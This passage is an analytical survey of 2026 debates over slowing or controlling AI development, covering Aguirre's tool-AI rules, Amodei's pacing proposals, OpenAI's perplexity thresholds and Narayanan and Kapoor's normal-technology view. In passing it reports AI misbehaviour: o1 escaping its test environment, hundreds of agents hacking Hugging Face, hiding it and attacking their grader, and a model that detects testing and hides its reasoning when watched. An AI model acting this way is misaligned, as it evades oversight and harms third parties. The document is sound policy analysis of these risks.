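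In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training models to be more effective also makes them more driven. They mention that OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. They add that companies are making their models more agentic because customers want this.

Aguirre concedes in a footnote that developers may struggle to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His rules therefore count a system as passive only if it stays passive "even under modest modification". This closes the loophole but greatly reduces what developers can build under the lighter rules, because adding a few lines of code is a modest modification. Leading models in 2026 would probably count as strong in all three properties. Aguirre wrote his proposal to stop companies from going further, but it would now also require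 them to license, restrict or withdraw products that people already use.

### Changing what competition rewards

Agents outcompete tools only under some liability laws. Suppose a company could earn $20 million a year more from an agent than from a tool, but the agent had a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm, for an expected harm of $50 million a year. Under ordinary liability, victims have to prove that the company was careless. If they could do so in one case out of ten, the company would expect to pay $5 million a year and would choose the agent. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so the company would expect to pay the full $50 million and would choose the tool.

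Liability works this way only if the company can pay. If it had $1 billion to lose, it would expect to pay at most $10 million a year, and the agent would be profitable again. Aguirre's rules on partners and executives would narrow the gap between the damages and what the company could pay, but they would do nothing about existential catastrophe, because no court could collect damages afterwards. He agrees that liability can't prevent the largest harms, so he also wants licences and caps.

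Gwern allows that regulation might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Drexler thinks this pressure is weakest for strategic decisions, which matter most. Firms and armies have reason to automate tactical decisions because speed helps them win trades and battles. Leaders have more time for strategic decisions, can compare different advice, and are reluctant to hand over decisions with such high stakes. This argument is plausible for a decision to go to war, but less reassuring about firms like Harrow and Dunn, where many small decisions add up to a large change that nobody chose.

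Karnofsky had already considered developers who would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He argued that people this careless would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so security measures would be needed to stop them. Stopping a rival state would require international agreement. Aguirre hopes that governments will come to see the race as suicidal, as the United States and the Soviet Union came to see nuclear war. That depends on convincing them that nobody could control a superintelligence, because a government that expected to control one would still have a strong reason to build it.

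Building tools instead of AGI also doesn't prevent concentration of power, because exclusive access to a superhuman tool could be enough to cause it. To address this, Aguirre proposes that public and non-profit bodies develop some of the AI, and that people be given AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

### Benefits from narrow and general systems

Aguirre claims that tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". On the Keep the Future Human website, Stuart Russell agrees that people can get the enormous benefits without AGI. According to Viet Nam News (2026), Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville told a forum in Seoul that tools built for specific problems, such as protein folding, could bring much of AI's financial and scientific benefit. Yampolskiy's claim is harder to defend because he means narrow systems, whereas Aguirre's tools include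 general systems that only answer questions or that work at about human level.

Protein folding is good evidence for both claims. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, and biologists decide which proteins to study and what to do with the results. Insilico Medicine used one specialised program to choose the protein target for rentosertib, a drug candidate for lung scarring, and another to design the molecule. A small Phase 2a trial published in 2025 gave encouraging results, but larger and longer trials still have to confirm them. More intelligent software could supply better candidates, but it couldn't much shorten the time doctors need to see how patients' lungs respond.

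General models produced the main results of 2026 in mathematics and software, including the Navier–Stokes proof and the Linux security patches that Genewein and colleagues list. These results count against the idea that narrow tools alone would bring most of the benefits.

The proof and the patches are more consistent with Aguirre's claim. The work required general ability and expert reasoning, and the models may have needed to work through many steps without help. But the models didn't need control of a company or a bank account, and people could check the proof and test the patches before relying on them. However, a model able to do this work could also run as an agent in places where people can't check it as easily.

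The comparison is also limited because companies have spent far more on general models than on narrow ones, so the results partly reflect spending. The value of the results is also hard to compare, since a proof about fluids may have no practical use for years and rentosertib may fail in larger trials. And people who want AI to run whole businesses without staff can't get that from tools. Aguirre would willingly give that up, but he accepts that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He replies that people could still build AGI once they knew how to make it safe, and that almost everyone would then share the rewards, though this would exclude people who had died in the meantime of diseases that AGI could have cured.

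## The case for building AGI and keeping people in charge

People who want to build AGI despite these dangers are less willing to accept the deaths such a delay would allow. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He and the leaders of OpenAI argue that people can have the benefits of AGI and stay in charge of it. Since the summer of 2026 they have also argued that doing both may require the industry to slow down.

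### Forecasts for medicine and poverty

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and estimates how much it would speed up progress in different fields. His estimates depend on how much extra intelligence helps with each task. Cells take days to grow and drug trials take years, and extra intelligence can't entirely remove those waits. But he thinks a shortage of talent also slows biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s,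 but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expects cures or prevention for most diseases, including most mental illness, and suggests that the human lifespan could double to about 150. He argues that slow clinical trials would matter less than they do now, since many are slow only because the drugs barely work. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

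He is less confident about poverty, because corruption and distrust of new treatments are harder to solve with intelligence. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries. If output per person grew that fast, it would rise from $2,000 to $75,000 in about 20 years. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy.

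These forecasts depend on more than better tools. Amodei wants AI to "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do", including telling people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. That is much more than AlphaFold does, and more than Aguirre would allow without proof of control. People could still choose which diseases matter, and Amodei doubts that governments should hand economic policy to an AI even if it could do the job.

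### Early results and the cost of waiting

The 5 to 10 years begin only when AI reaches the level Amodei describes, which he thought could happen as early as 2026, so most of his forecasts are not yet due. The clearest early support comes from mathematics. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when a stronger model began to solve one after another. This fits Amodei's view that many discoveries could already be made by someone clever enough. Unlike biology, though, mathematics doesn't require slow experiments. In medicine, rentosertib has not yet been shown to work in large trials, and the growth Amodei hopes for in poor countries has yet to appear.

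Delay could still lead to a great many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, putting off that moment by a year would mean about 20 million more deaths, and putting it off by six weeks would mean about 2.3 million more. Nobody knows whether a third is the right share, and the calculation applies only if the delay holds up the cures. If a treatment is waiting for the results of a five-year trial, releasing a smarter model six weeks sooner may not save anyone.

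A slowdown would also leave existing models in use. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that scientists and businesses could keep finding new uses for them while companies held off on building more powerful ones. She thinks today's models alone could transform medicine. If she is right, a slowdown would preserve much of the benefit, though it would still hurt patients whose cures depended on stronger models.

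### Why careful developers want to lead

Amodei also argues that refusing to build AGI wouldn't stop others from building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems, so it matters who builds them. He particularly fears that authoritarian states will build AGI first. His 2024 essay proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, partly by restricting rivals' access to chips, and then share the benefits with countries that supported it.

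Within the industry, he wants what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a successful and careful company makes its rivals more careful. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He admits that a company has more of this influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

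The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff. He argues that if Anthropic races towards superintelligence to make its rivals more careful, they will race too, and he considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. A company could also set an example without being in the lead, as Amodei concedes. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The fear of authoritarian states would then no longer apply, so Amodei would have to justify continuing by AI's benefits and his belief that developers can make it safe.

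The claim that others would continue is probably true in the short run. The leading companies are so close together that if one stopped alone, its rivals would soon pass it. But this doesn't settle whether Anthropic has done more to make the race safer or to speed it up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

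### How the companies came to accept limits

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now use extra time well.

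In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, signed it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Ball as saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

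That month also brought an example of what the signatories feared. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* describes how about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. Amodei adds that nobody had asked them to attack these targets, and that they also tried to break into the program grading their work. The agents did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His second reason for changing his mind is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors.

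Some people who accept this reasoning do not want to slow down now. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn that a slowdown could delay new cures and cheap robotic labour. They want governments to prepare now for a possible slowdown, choosing measures that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be smaller than the companies fear.

### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress,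 with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. The White House has since moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. He notes that it has advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

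The November essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block both the release of a model and its use inside the company. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next before people have understood the previous one.

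Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version voluntarily. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will use the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. He still rejects a complete pause.

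### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

In November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They write that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold in a series, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

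Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over the text is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

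Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The perplexity column below is calculated from these scores, assuming he used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that solved open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
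| Range where Pachocki expects the next big changes | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

He proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike Aguirre's cap on computation, this limit would usually reflect gains from better algorithms.

However, perplexity misses much of the capability that companies add after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while making its models much more capable.

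Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because a score depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. No model can predict every token with certainty, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that limit, a tiny improvement in score might bring a large gain in ability.

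To set a limit, developers also need some idea of what a model will be able to do at a given score. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower score caused the breakthrough in mathematics. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a date for one. Perplexity may be a good warning that a model has changed, but developers would still need other tests to find out how it has changed.

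### Microsoft's code and the Manchester Compact

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires the company's own models to accept correction and shutdown and forbids them from setting their own goals. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* says that a model must fail a task if finishing it would break a rule. Microsoft says it would give up some capability to keep people in control. But NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company will not use the code in training until 2027 and calls it a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models behave.

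In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement between states on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain would pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. Microsoft can adopt its code without anyone's consent, but only for its own models. A compact could cover every developer in the countries that joined, provided their governments enforced it.

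### Directing what people don't understand

People often direct experts whose work they can't follow. A hospital's board may know little about surgery, but it can compare death rates, ask other surgeons, and dismiss someone who keeps failing. The optimists' position requires similar oversight of AI. People would need reliable ways to find out whether a system was doing what they wanted, though they wouldn't have to understand every step it took.

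Those methods seem to be getting less reliable as models improve. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When researchers told the model that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Pachocki expects such problems to grow as models improve.

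This supports OpenAI's decision to make monitoring the first test, since a limit protects people only if developers stop before their checks fail. It also suggests the first limit is already urgent. Rodriguez adds that a threshold based on dangerous abilities may come too late, because a model that reaches it already exists and someone could steal it.

In a plan published in June, OpenAI wrote that entirely automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. The plan also includes building an automated AI researcher, partly because OpenAI thinks it needs AI's help to solve alignment. These aims are compatible if people can check the AI's research. Otherwise, OpenAI would be relying on AI to judge whether AI is safe, and whether people should ever accept that is a separate dispute.

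### Promises between rivals

Companies have sometimes given up an advantage without a law requiring it. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, a decision it says came at "a real competitive cost". Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

But each company could end its restraint whenever it chose, and the pressure to do so is strong because a company that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to let it relax some of them if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She expects the pressure to increase as AI takes over research, because a month's pause could then leave a company several months behind.

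Outsiders also can't easily check a promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus also says Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Embedded evaluators could give outsiders better evidence, but Mowshowitz says the companies haven't yet provided the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

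Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry, especially when the company he thinks is winning the race proposes it. Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than the federal government.

A law would bind every company, but it would need tests that companies couldn't easily manipulate. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone knows how to write rules that would stop an unwilling company from producing useless reports. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a different one for its real decisions.

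### What six weeks would gain

Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. That reasonably describes what Anthropic is risking, but not how much time society gains. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate makes it slightly too low, but doubling it would still give less than a week.

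The waiting periods would do more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the takeover of research by about two months and that of office work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the legal wait rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

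Olle Häggström (2026) finds the voluntary offer almost absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a loss of control. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world by building such systems should stop unconditionally, whatever its rivals do. Lifland is more positive about the 14-day rule, partly because it lets a company practise a method that governments could later extend.

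Even if the voluntary steps are only a demonstration of the law Amodei wants, that law also looks too weak by his own standard. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, while a 90-day wait would probably gain less than half a year. To gain that much time, the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably or block some training altogether.

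Lifland thinks even two years is too little time to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown lasting many years. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei responds to such proposals by saying that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. But if American companies are at most a year ahead, they can't take the extra two years he mentions unless they lose that lead or China slows down too.

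## The case that AI is an ordinary technology, and how fast people are handing it decisions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws. In their view, proposals to slow AI down, whether by six weeks or many years, wrongly assume that a much more capable model would change society soon after a company built it.

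Narayanan's description of AI as a "normal" technology has caused some confusion. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview for Persuasion, Mounk objects that something on the scale of electricity seems fairly abnormal. Narayanan means that the history of earlier powerful technologies is a good guide to how AI will spread and what people can do about it, not that AI is minor.

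### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods (such as large language models), the applications that companies build with them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve very fast. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers had to keep every round safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the work.

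Adoption takes longer still. Electric generators barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people. A hospital or law firm would have to make similar changes to get much out of AI, and some of those changes need new laws or the agreement of other organisations.

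People often don't use the AI tools they have access to. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began switching between quick and slow models automatically, and use of the slow ones rose dramatically. The low figure supports the point that habit slows adoption. The rise suggests that a company can get round habit by letting software make the choice, so adoption may become much faster once people no longer decide on each use themselves.

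### Why they reject superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no single scale of intelligence on which to rank species. Writers on superintelligence often use such a scale and expect AI to move far beyond humans on it. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they think AI working alone should be compared with people working with AI.

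They think AI alone will be far ahead of people at only a few tasks. Chess is one, because it rewards fast calculation and a human partner can hardly improve on the computer's move. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

MIRI and others expect very capable AI to become powerful, so they ask how to align it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable and concentrate on keeping power away from it, mostly by methods that engineers already use. An agent would have access only to the systems its job required. A circuit breaker would halt it if it crossed a set limit, auditors would test it before and during use, and designers would make its actions reversible where possible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that making a person approve every action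 would work, because the reviewers either stop reading or lose out to a less careful competitor, as Harrow did to Dunn.

People's work would shift towards telling AI what to do and checking the results. Something like this has already happened in factories, where workers program and monitor machines that do what people once did by hand. A truck that drives itself on the highway would still need someone to secure the freight, inspect the vehicle and deal with customers.

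Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to bring about most of this shift, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well, Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is easy to notice and to blame on a company. They admit that competition worked badly in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. People's loss of influence over their institutions would probably be at least as hard to trace. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap because a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines is one of the main dangers.

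They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research could show whether it is. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will take instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the fear that AI will behave well only until it has more power. They treat the second problem as a matter of engineering, and expect better AI to help detect such behavior.

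### How drastic measures could do harm

Some policies would help whether or not AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers, and many people who fear superintelligence want similar measures.

They disagree with those people about nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who has powerful AI. They argue that if the main danger is misuse, restricting AI would concentrate the market and deprive defenders of good tools. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so they would rely on email filters and secure browsers to stop phishing, and AI can improve both. An essay in Persuasion, replying to a call for a treaty against superintelligence, similarly argues that banning AI systems that could help someone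 design a deadly virus might also prevent the development of a universal vaccine.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they put forecasts of AI catastrophe in this category. That rule would be hard to follow, because governments often have to act on disputed forecasts, for example at the start of an epidemic. Governments can also lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, though by then a few companies may have become hard to challenge. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging open models could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if such a thing is possible.

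### What they have revised

AI can feel as if it is spreading unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed this feeling as a bias, but in their September 2025 guide they call that a mistake and say the feeling has a real cause. In the 1990s, people heard about home internet access years before they could afford it, and learned to use it gradually. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and everyone has to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption feel dramatically faster, although it is probably only slightly faster.

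They have changed their position more on recursive self-improvement. In the guide, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway, because better software can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. They conceded only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, that exception was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He still argued that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

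The qualified claim is easier to defend, but it no longer covers the case Amodei and Lifland fear most. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement has begun could fully accept the claim and still want a slowdown.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025), who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence mainly benefits the companies that build AI. By warning of a catastrophe that only they understand, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires a great deal of money and little interference. Talk of saving the world also makes it easier to value a company at hundreds of billions of dollars before it has shown it can reliably make a profit.

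O'Sullivan thinks events at OpenAI in November 2023 revealed the real priorities. The board tried to dismiss Sam Altman over his lack of candour. Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire him and any staff who followed him, and employees threatened to leave. Within days he was back, and most of the board members who had voted to remove him had left. O'Sullivan argues that governments set up bodies to study extreme future risks and neglect people AI already harms. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their toilet breaks, and the system automatically fires people who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them.

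Many people who warn about AI have no stake in these companies, however. Wiener and Good described the danger in the 1960s, when there was no AI industry to promote. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky has been making his case for almost two decades, and the policy he wants would end the companies' main project. O'Sullivan notes that donors sympathetic to the cause have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk. Those grants give researchers a reason to keep finding the subject important, but not a financial stake in a company like OpenAI.

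People in the industry also disagree about whether the warnings help them. *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (The Indian Express) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, complained early in 2026 that "doomer" talk had done "a lot of damage" and was scaring off investment. O'Sullivan's claim that companies use the warnings to avoid regulation also fits 2026 less well than 2025. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules. This doesn't prove good faith, since large companies can benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow.

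Having a motive to give a warning doesn't show that the warning is false. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar accusation against the other side, attributing the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. Neither accusation helps determine how dangerous AI is.

O'Sullivan's complaint about neglect is more important, although he doesn't show that governments would have protected warehouse workers if they had worried less about extinction. The American order he criticises for focusing on future models also dealt with labour and discrimination. His warehouse example does show that AI needn't be very capable to have power over people, because a company can let a fairly simple program end someone's employment.

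### Doing tasks and holding authority

An AI system does a task when it produces work that someone asked for. It has authority when its choices take effect and no one seriously considers refusing them. A model that writes an entire scientific paper has no authority over whether a journal prints it. The warehouse program does very little work but has a good deal of authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over tasks slowly while people keep authority, but Kulveit and colleagues expect authority to pass to AI along with the tasks. Slow adoption alone can't settle this disagreement, because people could still lose control gradually, over 40 years for example. A gradual loss would give them more time to notice and respond, but that time would help only if they kept enough authority to act.

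### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies are early adopters, so they may show what other organisations will do later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

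Some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, rather than from better models, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) explains. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and each independently had a 46% chance of success, agents would finish about 2% of projects without help. At 90% per task, they would finish 59%. A steady rise in success on short tasks could therefore produce a sudden change in how much research the agents can do alone.

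These figures measure tasks, but OpenAI gave more evidence about authority in its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). In it, OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue and whether to release a model. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

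By November, people were doing a slightly smaller share of the thinking. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

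Researchers also have less time to check each piece of work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. A researcher who spent all eight hours supervising would have less than an hour and a half to check each day of agent work. More than a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once, which would leave at most half an hour for each. Limited checking matters because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that automatic monitoring and spot checks can replace reading everything. That may be right, but then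 much depends on how good the monitoring is.

Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues also tested AI agents' research judgement directly (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, 2026). They gave leading agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days to work. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after weak tests on poor data. They stopped with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats and carried on.

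Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But the result agrees with what OpenAI's staff say about their agents' judgement. It also suggests that people still hold authority in AI research largely because their judgement is better than AI's. Better models could remove that reason, so a rule that reserved certain decisions for people would protect their authority for longer.

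### Freelance projects and programming

Narayanan and Kapoor have long complained that AI tests reward the wrong skills. A bar exam mostly tests recall, while lawyers spend their time on work that has no single right answer. The Remote Labor Index addresses much of this complaint. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave AI agents 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

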